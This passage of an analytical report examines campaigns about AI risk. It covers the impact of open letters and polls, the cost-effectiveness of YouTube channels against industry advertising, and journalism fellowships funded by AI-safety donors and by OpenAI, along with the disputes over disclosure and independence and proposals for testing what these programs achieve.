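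Campaigns also supply quotations for journalists to use. The press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which now carries a later date than the launch, quotes 13 people, including Prince Harry.

In a poll the institute released at the same time, 64 percent of Americans said developers should not build superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the unregulated status quo. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, used the second figure to claim that 95 percent "don't want a race to superintelligence". But some of that 95 percent may want only modest rules or may have no opinion, so the 64 percent figure is a better guide. The poll came before the coverage, so it cannot show what the statement achieved.

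### Three letters and what followed them

The institute's first letter, in March 2023, asked AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It was widely publicised, but Semafor wrote that Silicon Valley did not heed it. A week after the letter, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Time* that AI development should be shut down, and in early May Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI.

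On May 30 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it. The statement did not ask them to stop anything, which probably made it easier to sign than the first letter but also meant that nobody could later check whether they had followed it.

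The 2025 statement did make a demand. The institute's summary of signatories mentions researchers from the biggest AI companies but none of their chief executives. The statement's 30 words could be read in different ways. Tegmark said that experts wanted to ban superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

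The statement had more than 15,000 signatures by that evening and almost 65,000 within the month, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The newsletter lists the Associated Press, Fox, CNBC, CBS, the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* among the outlets that covered the statement. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Nobody seems to have published a count of the articles about any of the three letters.

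Search data give a rough idea of public interest. Searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly to a small peak after the 2023 statement, and Trippenbach and colleagues found that the international AI summit at Bletchley Park that November had little effect. They also report that searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025. But Google Trends scales every line on a chart to the chart's highest point, and they plotted "AI regulation" only alongside "AI suicide", which spiked so high that almost any other term would look flat beside it. Their data also end a month before the superintelligence statement.

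The Existential Risk Observatory ran awareness surveys before and after each letter, but the only rise that clearly exceeded its margin of error came over the 20 months that included the superintelligence statement. GPT-4's release and Hinton's departure from Google also occurred in the periods around the 2023 letters, so even a large rise then would not have shown that a letter caused it.

Officials may have paid more attention to the letters than the public did. At Bletchley Park, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The British organisers said that existing international and national processes were better suited to addressing bias, misinformation and job losses. The letters may have influenced that agenda, but GPT-4 may have too.

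### Op-eds, a book and films

An op-ed lets campaigners make their whole argument without a reporter choosing the quotations or adding a rebuttal. That could matter a good deal, since AI Impacts' participants tended to lower their estimates of the risk when they saw objections next to an argument. Readers' estimates of the risk rose after each of the two *Time* op-eds the Observatory tested, but its groups were too small to show which op-ed worked better.

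Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out in September 2025. A book takes hours to read, so more people may encounter its argument through interviews, reviews and talks than by reading it. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that the title works against the book, because reminders of death make people defensive. The Harvard audience did not react defensively, but people who avoid the subject of death would probably not have come to hear Soares.

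Trippenbach and colleagues cite three films that they say increased public attention to their subjects, the nuclear war drama *The Day After* (1983) and the documentaries *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006) and *Blackfish* (2013). *The Day After* is an awkward example for their argument because nuclear war is also a threat of mass death. They reply that the danger was not abstract to viewers in 1983, who knew what had happened to Hiroshima and many of whom had lived through the Second World War. If they are right, a film about AI escaping control should affect audiences more after a well-known real incident than before one. Researchers could test this by showing the same film to people who have just read about an incident and people who have not.

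### Minutes watched per dollar

Online video is the only one of these methods with detailed public estimates of cost. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”*, compared YouTube channels about AI risk using this formula:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa is the importance of the audience, with an average person counting as 1. Qf measures how well the video conveys an important message, compared with the videos of Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches the evaluator's values. Dividing the total by the cost, including the value of unpaid work, gave about 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar for good channels.

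The table shows minutes before any adjustment for quality, which makes the methods easier to compare.

| Method | Basis of the estimate | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Super Bowl advertisement, 2025 | $8 million for 30 seconds, 120 million viewers | about 8 |
| Paid promotion on YouTube | 3 cents for 15 seconds | about 8 |
| Paying people to watch | Average world income of $6 an hour | 10 |
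| Robert Miles's channel | 31.6 million minutes, about $1 million | about 32 |
| *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute drama | 507,000 views, a third watched, $20,000 | about 228 |

The first two figures exclude the cost of making the advertisement or video. The last uses the film's prize money in place of its actual cost, which could be higher or lower. Mox, which is offering a paid fellowship to 20 video creators, estimates a typical return of about 120 minutes per dollar.

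On these figures, Miles's channel does four times as well as a Super Bowl advertisement. Most of its further advantage in the ranking comes from the quality scores, since Abramovitch and Chen rate its audience at 12. They chose that score partly because nearly everyone they asked named Miles first, but they mostly asked people at a San Francisco workspace and a social event. Such a sample is good for finding out who reaches future AI safety researchers, but not who reaches voters.

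Some of the inputs were also badly wrong. The creator of The Inside View, one of the channels, supplied viewing data that raised the estimate for its TikTok clips from 18 minutes per dollar to 160. The creator also pointed out that the figures for the Future of Life Institute's podcast used the 17 million views of the institute's whole YouTube channel, when the podcast had about one million. The quality scores varied just as much, with Abramovitch and Chen giving The Inside View's YouTube videos 0.2 overall and the creator giving them 2.7.

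Even perfect data on minutes watched would not show how many people changed their minds. Suppose two videos each attract a million minutes of viewing. The first has 100,000 viewers who watch for 10 minutes each, and 70 percent of them are unconvinced. The second has 10,000 fans who watch for 100 minutes each, and only 10 percent of them are unconvinced. If each video persuades 10 percent of its unconvinced viewers, the first converts 7,000 people and the second converts 100. The second video is longer and might persuade a larger share, but it could convert at most 1,000 people because the rest of its viewers are already convinced.

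The ranking changes again if videos are judged by the actions viewers take. A video by the channel Siliconversations that repeatedly urged viewers to email their representatives led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views. A polished animation made with the same campaign group, ControlAI, had about 18 times as many views but apparently led to far fewer emails. Emails are a closer measure of what campaigners want than minutes watched, but many of the people who sent them may already have agreed with the video and only needed to be asked.

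### The industry's advertising

AI companies spend far more than the campaigners. The table gives the analytics firm iSpot's estimates of spending on advertising on traditional American television, in millions of dollars (Marketing Brew, 2026).

| Company | All of 2025 | January 1 to April 20, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google (AI products) | 190.5 | 81.7 |
| Meta | 65.7 | 64.2 |
| OpenAI | 65.5 | 64.9 |
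| Microsoft | 61.1 | 34.4 |
| Anthropic | 16.5 | 21.1 |

The five spent about $266 million in under four months, two-thirds of what they spent in all of the previous year. The 2026 figures include the Super Bowl, so the pace may not have lasted. Rational Animations, one of the best-funded channels in the YouTube ranking, had spent about $4.4 million in total since it began.

Television accounts for the smaller part of AI companies' advertising spending. Generative AI platforms spent more than $1 billion on American digital advertising in 2025, according to *Google and Microsoft Are Willing to Pay Content Creators Up to $600,000* (Shibu, 2026). A narrower estimate in eWeek's *OpenAI Eyes 60-Second Super Bowl Ad as AI Competition Heats Up* put digital spending by a group that included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Perplexity at $426 million, more than triple the 2024 figure.

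Much of this advertising is meant to sell products. Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials pointed out that its chatbot, Claude, carries no ads (Fortune, 2026), which is unrelated to whether AI is safe. Microsoft recruited popular influencers, including Alix Earle, to increase downloads of its Copilot assistant among young people (Forgash, 2025). Google and Microsoft have paid some creators $400,000 to $600,000 each for campaigns lasting several months, according to CNBC reporting summarised by Shibu. Jack Lepiarz, a creator with more than seven million followers, refuses all such deals because of AI's effect on people's jobs.

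Nicole Greene, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Marketing Brew that companies had begun an "ad blitz to build trust" in AI because they need users and their data. Anthropic has tripled its communications staff to about 80 over several years, according to Fortune (2026), and has offered as much as $400,000 a year for one senior post.

Executives' interviews require little spending, so they do not show up in these totals. The price OpenAI reportedly paid for the talk show TBPN gives some idea of what a friendly setting is worth to a company. But executives do not use interviews only to reassure people. Amodei's forecast about white-collar jobs, for example, frightened many more people than it can have comforted.

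Build American AI has more openly political aims. It is an offshoot of Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. At its launch, the group planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the spring of 2026, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). The group wants federal rules instead of state ones, and the fund's leaders promised to "challenge the misinformation being spread by ideological groups". In August 2026, when it had about $50 million, the group began a campaign to promote data centers in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin.

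The group describes the more than 500,000 people on its list as grassroots supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had spent $500,000 to $600,000, or roughly a dollar per sign-up, on advertisements that collected sign-ups. The advertisements had 10 to 12 million views, or about 20 to 24 for each sign-up. Some said that Congress must act, but the group's template letter to legislators asks them to remove unnecessary regulations, so people who signed up may have wanted opposite things. Signatories of the superintelligence statement at least saw the demand they were supporting, though neither list shows how many people would do anything more.

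Some of the promotion may be hidden. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, an investigation by a campaign group, concluded in November 2026 that more than 80 influencers on X had probably been paid to share mostly pro-industry articles. Most did not disclose any payment. One post that did disclose it mentioned Build American AI.

Money for campaigns to regulate AI comes from industry as well as advocacy groups. Anthropic is the only disclosed donor to Public First Action, which campaigns for stricter rules and describes its opponents as "Big Tech". The Future of Life Institute started its own multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026.

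There is little evidence about whether the industry's spending has changed public opinion. In a Pew survey from June 2025, 50 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37 percent in 2021, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. The survey preceded most of the 2026 advertising. Marketing Brew described reactions to the AI commercials at the Super Bowl as "sharply negative", but also mentioned surveys in which more people see benefits in AI tools. A company could learn more by withholding its advertisements from randomly chosen cities and comparing poll results there with those elsewhere, but no company has published results from such a test.

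### Whether the warnings led to action

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that three years of prominent warnings about extinction produced no mass mobilisation. They have reasonable evidence for the period up to mid-2025. Searches stayed low, concern about losing control of AI held steady in various polls, and respondents in five countries ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. But they had no direct measure of mobilisation, and they acknowledge that data on donations or membership would be better than data on searches.

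Awareness has risen since then, according to the Observatory's surveys, but most of the rise came long after the 2023 letters. The letters might have had a delayed effect by giving reporters a familiar story and a list of experts to call when something went wrong. Researchers could check this by counting how many articles about the 2026 incidents mentioned the letters or quoted people who signed them.

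Regulation also advanced in the autumn of 2025, when California's governor signed two AI laws. One makes AI companies disclose their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers, which addresses the kind of risk the letters warned about. The other requires chatbots to have better safeguards against suicide, the kind of harm Trippenbach and colleagues would emphasise. The Future of Life Institute reported both laws in the same newsletter as its superintelligence statement, but the governor had signed them before the statement came out.

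The first law passed without the mass movement that Trippenbach and colleagues consider necessary. Open letters may work mainly by influencing officials, who notice when Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies sign them. Google search data would not show this influence. Warnings up to 2025 do seem to have failed to mobilise the public, but they may still have influenced policy.

### Attention and money for other AI harms

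Hoes and Gilardi found little sign in their experiments that headlines about extinction distract individual readers from present harms. The headlines could still take attention and money from groups that work on those harms, and some counts from 2023 are relevant to that question.

Searches for most of these subjects grew after the surge of interest in existential risk that spring. Compared with the months between ChatGPT's release and the surge, searches for "AI ethics" rose by 1.0 standard deviation, for copyright by 1.3 and for algorithmic bias by 0.5. Searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell by 0.5. General interest in AI was growing too, which could hide a distraction effect. A regression that allows for this general interest links a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk to a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the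 Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other estimates are close to zero. All these estimates would be wrong if anything besides general interest in AI affected both kinds of search, as a big news story easily could.

Prominent critics of AI's present harms also gained Twitter followers faster during and after the surge. Meredith Whittaker, Arvind Narayanan and Emily Bender all saw sudden jumps, perhaps partly because reporters wanted someone to respond to the warnings.

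Grants are harder to explain away. The table shows three cases in which a foundation supported the same organisation before and after ChatGPT's release.

| Foundation and recipient | Grant in 2021 | Grant in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57 million over 5 years | $1.33 million over 3 years |
| Ford, Distributed AI Research Institute | $1.00 million over 3 years | $1.10 million over 2 years |
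| MacArthur, AI for the People | $0.20 million over 2 years | $0.35 million over 2 years |

All three grants grew, and the annual amount of the first almost quadrupled. On November 1, 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without a timetable. Foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so some of these decisions may predate the surge. Nobody knows what the recipients would have received if extinction had never made headlines, but these figures are hard to reconcile with a sudden loss of funding.

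Government activity is less one-sided. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy. But only one of the four roundtables on risk at the Bletchley Park summit dealt with threats to democracy, human rights and equality. A summit has a fixed number of sessions, so one subject can displace another on the agenda even while funding for both grows.

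## Programs that train and pay journalists to cover AI

Some donors pay for reporters, courses and whole news teams, hoping for more or better coverage of AI over several years, whereas an open letter or a Super Bowl commercial usually gets attention for a few days.

Programs support journalists who cover AI in several ways. In a placement, a donor pays for a reporter to work in a newsroom for months. A reporting grant covers the costs of one investigation, such as travel, records requests and the journalist's time. An institutional grant goes to a news organisation, which may use it to set up a team or start a show. Short courses teach the basics, such as how companies train and test a language model, and reporting guides explain how other journalists carried out an investigation. In an expert briefing, a specialist answers reporters' questions on topics such as a new law or a major release.

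A course or guide can reach hundreds of journalists cheaply, but their editors may not want the stories they have learned to write. A placement adds only one reporter's time to a newsroom's AI coverage. An institutional grant can create jobs, but they may not last after the funding ends.

### The Tarbell fellowship

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, founded in 2022, runs the best-known placement program. According to its *Fellowship* page, the latest round took applications from September 28 to November 22, 2026. Applicants do a work test in December or January, then interview with Tarbell, and interview with newsrooms in February or March. Selection ends in late March.

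*Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell*, a 2025 forum post by a staff member, mentions more than 2,000 applications. The 2025 group had 16 fellows, so if the numbers stay similar, fewer than one applicant in 100 will get in.

Fellows spend the summer in a full-time remote course on AI and journalism, with guest lectures and graded assignments, then meet in person for a week. From September to May they work as reporters in a newsroom, and some stay for another year. Past hosts include CBS News, *Time* and *MIT Technology Review*. Salaries run from $75,000 to $120,000, or up to $135,000 for senior fellows with at least seven years' experience. The stipend advertised for the 2025 round was $50,000, according to *The Case for Journalism on AI*.

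During the placement, the newsroom's editors direct the fellow's work. Cillian Crosson, who runs Tarbell, told Semafor that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles".

Tarbell pays its fellows' salaries, so a newsroom's decision to host one is weak evidence that it values AI coverage. Report for America, a non-profit that places reporters in local newsrooms, makes its hosts share the cost. In Washington State, hosts will pay half of a fellow's salary in the first year, 66 percent in the second and 80 percent in the third, according to the Kent Reporter column *More details, and friction, around Washington news fellowship* (2026). The organisation's director said the formula was meant to wean newsrooms off its support.

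Sharing costs also causes problems. Mario Lotmore, who owns the biweekly *Lynnwood Times*, said he would have to pay a fellow $62,000, much more than local journalists usually earn, and then give his other employee a raise. Tarbell's salaries could also cause resentment among experienced reporters who earn less than a new fellow.

### Tarbell's grants and donors

In October 2026 Tarbell pledged to give newsrooms and other media projects at least $10 million by the end of 2027. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) broke the news and described Tarbell as close to the AI safety movement. The first two grants were $250,000 for NPR's Power and Influence team and $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a new twice-weekly show by the technology journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose. Together they are about 7 percent of the pledge. Applications for the current round close on December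 11.

The grant to *Machine Gods*, which is made mainly for video, marks a change of approach. In the post a year earlier, the staff member had explained that Tarbell focused on prestigious, mostly text-based outlets rather than podcasts or video because careful news reporting was the foundation for everything else people said about events.

*Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) lists the subjects Tarbell wants to fund, including investigations of the leading AI companies, lobbying, policy, incidents, China, jobs and AI's "transformative potential". Extinction is not on the list, though reporting on companies and incidents could well involve it.

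Tarbell also gives individual journalists $1,000 to $20,000 for a reporting project. Applicants don't need an outlet lined up, but Tarbell prefers projects meant for established and influential publications (Otoibhi, *Tarbell Center opens applications for journalism grants on AI reporting*). In 2025 it planned to give out $350,000 in these grants.

Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a database of AI safety grants, lists $26.0 million in grants to Tarbell between 2022 and 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, supplied 89 percent of that money. The foundation manages the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The investor Jaan Tallinn gave 8 percent, and the Future of Life Institute gave $150,000, or 0.6 percent.

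Tarbell says its purpose is independent journalism that helps society deal with advanced AI. Its main donor, Open Philanthropy, has not always given the same reason for supporting it. When Open Philanthropy recommended an early grant of $575,000 for the fellowship, it categorized the grant as building the community of people who work to reduce global catastrophic risks.

### The Pulitzer Center and the Omidyar Network

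Other donors pay for AI reporting because they worry more about the harm AI is already doing. In September 2026, the Pulitzer Center announced nine new AI Accountability Fellows from five continents. They will spend ten months investigating data centers, governments' use of AI to make decisions, and surveillance, working for their own outlets or as freelancers. The center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* accuses technology companies of "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives". The program's donors include the Ford and MacArthur foundations, which also fund campaigners against present harms.

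For the first time, each fellow must also write an impact plan that sets out who could use the findings and how to reach them. Fellows then write up their methods for a library that other reporters can use. The Center also offers reporting grants and free online training in several languages, according to Opportunities for Youth's *Pulitzer Center AI Accountability Fellowship 2025-2026* (2026).

The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that wants digital technology to spread power more widely, pays freelancers to report for six months. It advertised five places for the start of 2026 and chose nine people. Their subjects include the Pentagon's ties to Silicon Valley, AI in schools and the gig workers behind AI systems (Omidyar Network, 2026). Jasmine Sun, the newsletter writer who defended Dario Amodei's jobs forecast as sincere, is covering the subcultures of the AI industry. Another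 of the nine, Varsha Bansal, was in the Pulitzer Center's first group of AI fellows in 2022. The Omidyar Network also helps to fund the Pulitzer Center's program, so it may support the same journalist twice.

The table compares the three programs. Omidyar residents receive $8,000 a month plus $2,000 for travel, according to the listing *Reporters in Residence (Winter 2026)*.

| | Tarbell fellowship | Pulitzer Center fellowship | Omidyar residency |
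|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16 (2025) | 9 (2026–27) | 9 (early 2026) |
| Length | 12 months, nine in a newsroom | 10 months | 6 months |
| Payment | $75,000 to $135,000 | Up to $25,000 | $50,000 |
| Workplace | Host newsroom | Own outlet or freelance | Freelance |
| Main emphasis | Advanced AI, its makers and its regulation | AI's effects on communities | Power in the AI industry, work and inequality |

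In many countries, the Pulitzer Center's payment is too small to live on for ten months, so its program works more like a large reporting grant with training. Of the three programs, only Tarbell's fellowship gives a newsroom a full-time reporter.

### Paying newsrooms to use AI

OpenAI gives journalism about as much as Tarbell's donors do, but mostly to help newsrooms use AI rather than cover it. Its largest known grants go through two American non-profits that support local news.

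| Recipient | Cash | Credits for OpenAI's products |
|---|---|---|
| American Journalism Project, 2023 | $5 million | $5 million |
| American Journalism Project, renewal for two years | $5 million | $3 million |
| Lenfest Institute, September 2026 | $5 million | $5 million |

The OpenAI contributions counted here come to $15 million in cash and $13 million in credits, though the credits probably cost OpenAI less than their face value. The total leaves out OpenAI's first contribution to the Lenfest Institute in 2024 and the undisclosed sum it is paying for four local Axios newsrooms.

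The Lenfest money has paid for engineers in 11 news organisations. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* that one of them built a chatbot that searches the *Philadelphia Inquirer*'s archives, and that two other newsrooms adapted it. The institute will not fund newsrooms that mainly want AI to replace human reporting and writing. The American Journalism Project has passed OpenAI's money to 31 local news organisations for work such as data analysis, translation and fundraising, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*.

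OpenAI also trains journalists, and has given sessions this year at the conferences of four American journalists' associations. OpenAI (2026) announced more than 400 free ChatGPT subscriptions for students and staff at two journalism schools, Medill at Northwestern University and Newmark at the City University of New York. The company also helped fund an ethics program at New York University in 2023.

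The Axios deal is different because it pays for reporting. The Pittsburgh newsroom, for example, was to have three reporters of its own, according to Nieman Lab. But they cover their city, and AI is only one of many subjects they might write about.

None of this support pays for stories about AI, but it could still affect them. Regular use of ChatGPT may correct the outdated ideas about it that Sun noticed in some technology journalists. A publisher whose archive search runs on free credits may also be less keen to investigate the company that supplies them. The *Inquirer*'s technology chief said that processing more than 270,000 archive images had cost about 5 cents each, or some $13,500, and that he would rather use the credits than pay. That is a small sum for a metropolitan newspaper, but it would matter more to a newsroom of five.

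The Pulitzer Center's *The Complicated Relationship Between Journalism Funding and Tech* (2026) argues that earlier technology companies often concentrated their funding and training for journalists in places where the companies faced the most pressure from regulators, and that publishers came to depend on them despite their conflicting interests.

The *Seattle Times* and the *San Francisco Standard* take part in the Lenfest program and are also Tarbell partner newsrooms. The *Standard* received $150,000 from Lenfest for projects that include an AI-powered app, according to Gazetteer SF's *San Francisco Standard is going ‘AI-native’*. If donors' money affects coverage, the two programs' donors could influence these newsrooms in opposite directions.

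### The NBC News dispute

NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (October 15, 2025) reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven non-profits critical of the company as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk. The non-profits called the subpoenas too broad and a form of intimidation.

The reporter was a Tarbell fellow, and one of the groups in the story was the Future of Life Institute, which helps fund Tarbell. OpenAI complained privately to NBC News about this connection. NBC then added a note to the story explaining the connection, without announcing the change. Semafor revealed the complaint that December and reported that OpenAI objected to who had paid for the reporting, not to the reporting itself. OpenAI declined to comment.

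Crosson replied that OpenAI was trying to discredit independent reporting instead of answering its findings, and that a strict firewall separated Tarbell's funding from its fellows' work. Naina Bajekal of Coefficient Giving, a former executive editor of *Time*, said the foundation had no part in coverage decisions. An executive at another outlet that had worked with Tarbell accused OpenAI of "looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward".

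OpenAI was right that the story needed a disclosure. The institute was one of the groups accusing OpenAI, and it had given money to Tarbell, which paid the reporter. Readers could reasonably want to know that, even though the institute provided only a tiny share of Tarbell's income (somewhat more than 0.6 percent at the time, because Tarbell has received more grants since). But the omission doesn't make the story wrong. Other reporters can ask to see a subpoena, and OpenAI is not known to have disputed any fact in the article.

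Semafor had a Tarbell fellow on its staff in 2025, but ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. Its media editor asked a specialist in the ethics of non-profit journalism about the dispute, but the specialist declined to comment because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

### What a firewall covers

An editorial firewall is a rule that keeps donors out of decisions about stories. AJI, the institute behind the news site NOTUS, has adopted the Institute for Nonprofit News's standard version. Under that version, a newsroom may accept donations for coverage of a particular topic, but donors have no right to review or influence the coverage.

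An editorial firewall cannot remove the influence that donors and programs have before a reporter starts work. Tarbell chooses a few people from a very large pool of applicants, teaches them for three months and decides which subjects its grants will favour. If its selectors tend to prefer applicants who expect AI to match humans within a few years over equally good writers who think this is decades away, coverage may change even if nobody at Tarbell discusses a story with an editor.

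Tarbell says it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". However, people who disagree about where AI is heading may also disagree about what counts as understanding it. Tarbell also recruits on a forum for effective altruists. Its notice there, *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, lists several reasons to become a journalist, including to "drive engagement with specific policy proposals", which a newsroom would not normally put in a job advertisement.

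The newsrooms' own interviews are a safeguard, because an editor can turn down a candidate who seems to be campaigning. Tarbell also has a practical reason to avoid choosing only people who worry about extinction. The staff member wrote in the post that if it did, critics would accuse it of manipulating journalism, "and they'd be right".

Transformer, Tarbell's own publication about AI, has a more detailed policy than most. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* says that staff take seriously the possibility that AI will radically reshape society. The policy requires a disclosure whenever a story covers one of Transformer's funders or quotes a funder's employee, and it bars staff from owning shares in individual companies they cover. It does not require staff to disclose friendships, which could be a significant gap in a field where many researchers, donors and writers know each other.

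### The record on disclosure

Some programs require a credit on the work they fund. The Omidyar Network's Tech Journalism Fund, which gives $5,000 to $25,000 per project, is one of them (Omidyar Network, 2025). Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile commentary, acknowledges that articles supported by Tarbell's grants carry a line crediting the Tarbell Center for the funding. Axios disclosed its own deal with OpenAI at the end of its report on the company's local news funding.

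These notes vary in detail. The credit that Dossier quotes names Tarbell but not Tarbell's donors, so few readers could connect it with Coefficient Giving. A general credit would not have been enough in the NBC case either, because the conflict involved a donor that appeared in the story. Someone has to check the people and groups in each article against a list of donors, and it isn't clear whether that was the job of the fellow, the newsroom or Tarbell.

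Nobody seems to have counted how often such disclosures are missing. Tarbell publishes lists of its donors and of stories it has supported, so a researcher could find the stories that name a donor and record which ones disclosed the link. The researcher could do the same for stories about OpenAI at newsrooms that take OpenAI's money. Without those counts, it is unclear whether the lapse OpenAI noticed in the NBC story is rare or common.

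### Arguments over the funding

Supporters of these programs argue that the news business underfunds reporting on AI. *The Case for Journalism on AI* points out that sites that depend on clicks have little reason to pay for long investigations. If donors withdrew, many newsrooms would rely more on company announcements, so they would not necessarily become more independent.

Critics reply that donors with strong views on AI should not choose who reports on it. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* noted that NBC News hired its fellow a month before announcing major layoffs. A newsroom that is cutting staff may keep covering the subjects donors pay for and drop others. Semafor's media editor, Max Tani, praised fellows' scoops but suggested editors might want to think twice about such arrangements when trust in the media was at a record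 low.

Some critics also suspect a commercial motive. Semafor describes Open Philanthropy as having ties to Anthropic, and Dossier calls Moskovitz a major shareholder in the company. If so, stories that damage OpenAI could raise the value of an investment held by Tarbell's main donor. But Tani found that fellows had written critically about both companies, and sometimes positively about AI.

The *Examiner* tried to show that the funding had affected coverage. It reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. But it didn't explain how it sorted the articles, and it didn't compare them with articles by other AI reporters. Many of the subjects it cited, including deepfakes, biased models, cheating and data centers' energy use, are also commonly covered by journalists with no connection to Tarbell. Critics of extinction warnings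 often want more stories on these subjects.

Donor funding is easiest to defend when a story rests on documents and test results that others can check, because readers can then judge the findings regardless of who paid for them. Readers can't check in the same way whether a newsroom ignored a more important story because nobody offered to fund it, so the objection that donors influence which subjects get covered is harder to answer.

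### What the programs have produced

The programs have plenty of output to show. Tarbell's fellowship grew from seven people in 2024 to 16 in 2025, with placements at Bloomberg, the *Guardian*, *Time* and other large outlets. Some fellows get permanent jobs. Kai Williams, for example, moved from Tarbell's support to a newsletter's payroll, according to Understanding AI's *We're building a different kind of AI newsroom*. OpenAI evidently took NBC's scoop on subpoenas seriously.

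The Pulitzer Center credits its former fellows' work with leading to new legislation in Brazil and with uncovering evidence used in lawsuits. To assess the claim about Brazil, a researcher would need to know whether the bill existed before the story appeared, just as Australia's plans for AI standards existed before the Medicare breach.

*The Case for Journalism on AI* also gives examples of reporting that seems to have had an effect. After Vox revealed the restrictive agreements OpenAI made with departing employees, the company changed them. An investigation by the technology site 404 Media into an AI platform that generated sexual images led a cloud provider to drop the platform. A *Financial Times* essay on "god-like AI" reportedly helped create the political will for Britain's AI taskforce. These examples are good reasons to think AI journalism can matter, but the post doesn't credit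 Tarbell with any of them, and it says the effect of a particular article is hard to measure.

The closest thing to a comparison between Tarbell fellows and other journalists comes from Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher whom several fellows had interviewed. While recommending a $10,000 donation to Tarbell, he wrote that the fellows had read the relevant paper, asked critical questions and made far fewer factual errors than the average journalist. Even if he is right, the fellows may have been unusually careful before Tarbell selected them.

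Others who assessed Tarbell were less sure. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz doubted whether people who want to cover AI need fellowships at all, since technology reporting was already increasing every day. Marcus Abramovitch, who helped rank YouTube channels by cost, donated to Tarbell but worried that it had not been very cost-effective as it grew rapidly, though he said he had not done many calculations.

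No independent or controlled evaluation of the Tarbell, Pulitzer Center or Omidyar programs appears to have been published, so it is unclear what would have happened without the money. Tarbell says its grants fund stories that would "otherwise go unreported", but a count of funded stories cannot confirm this. Without the funding, a talented fellow might have found another job covering AI, a newsroom might have assigned its own reporter, or a competitor might have published the same story a week later.

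### How to test them

The simplest test would compare reporting grant proposals that Tarbell narrowly accepted with ones it narrowly rejected, and check a year later which had become published stories. The two groups should be similar in quality, so the difference between them would show roughly how many stories the grants added.

Suppose 80 of 100 narrowly accepted proposals led to published articles, as did 35 of 100 narrowly rejected ones. The grants would then have added about 45 articles, with a margin of error of about 12, since about 35 of the 80 would have been published without them. Dossier puts Tarbell's average payment at $7,600 per article. At that rate, the 80 articles would cost $608,000, or about $13,500 for each additional one.

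Rejected applicants might get money from another donor, such as the Omidyar Network. The test would then measure what Tarbell adds beyond what other funders provide. That is the right measure for Tarbell's donors, but not for judging donor-funded journalism as a whole.

The fellowship is harder to test because it is so small. Researchers could compare applicants just above and just below the pass mark on the work test, but most of those who pass will not become fellows. If a fellowship doubled someone's chance of covering AI two years later, from 30 to 60 percent, and one in ten of those just above the mark got a place, the group above the mark would be only 3 percentage points ahead of the group below. Researchers would need about 3,800 people on each side to detect that difference reliably, which is more than apply in a year.

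Comparing fellows with runners-up from the final interviews would be more practical. To detect a rise from 30 to 60 percent, researchers would need about 40 people in each group, which would take three years of fellowships at the 2025 size. Runners-up may be slightly weaker candidates, so Tarbell could draw lots among finalists whom newsrooms would be equally happy to take.

A separate test, like a test of licensing deals, would compare newsrooms that have taken a fellow with those still waiting for their first. Outlets take their first fellow in different years, so researchers could use the ones still waiting to estimate how coverage would have changed without a fellow. For example, if an outlet went from 20 AI articles a month to 29 while those still waiting went from 20 to 26, the placement would have added three articles a month. If the fellow wrote six, the newsroom's other reporters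 must have written about three fewer than they would have without the fellow.

This comparison could mislead if outlets ask for a fellow just as they decide to expand their AI coverage. Tarbell could avoid the problem by finding more willing newsrooms than it has fellows and choosing at random which ones get a fellow first.

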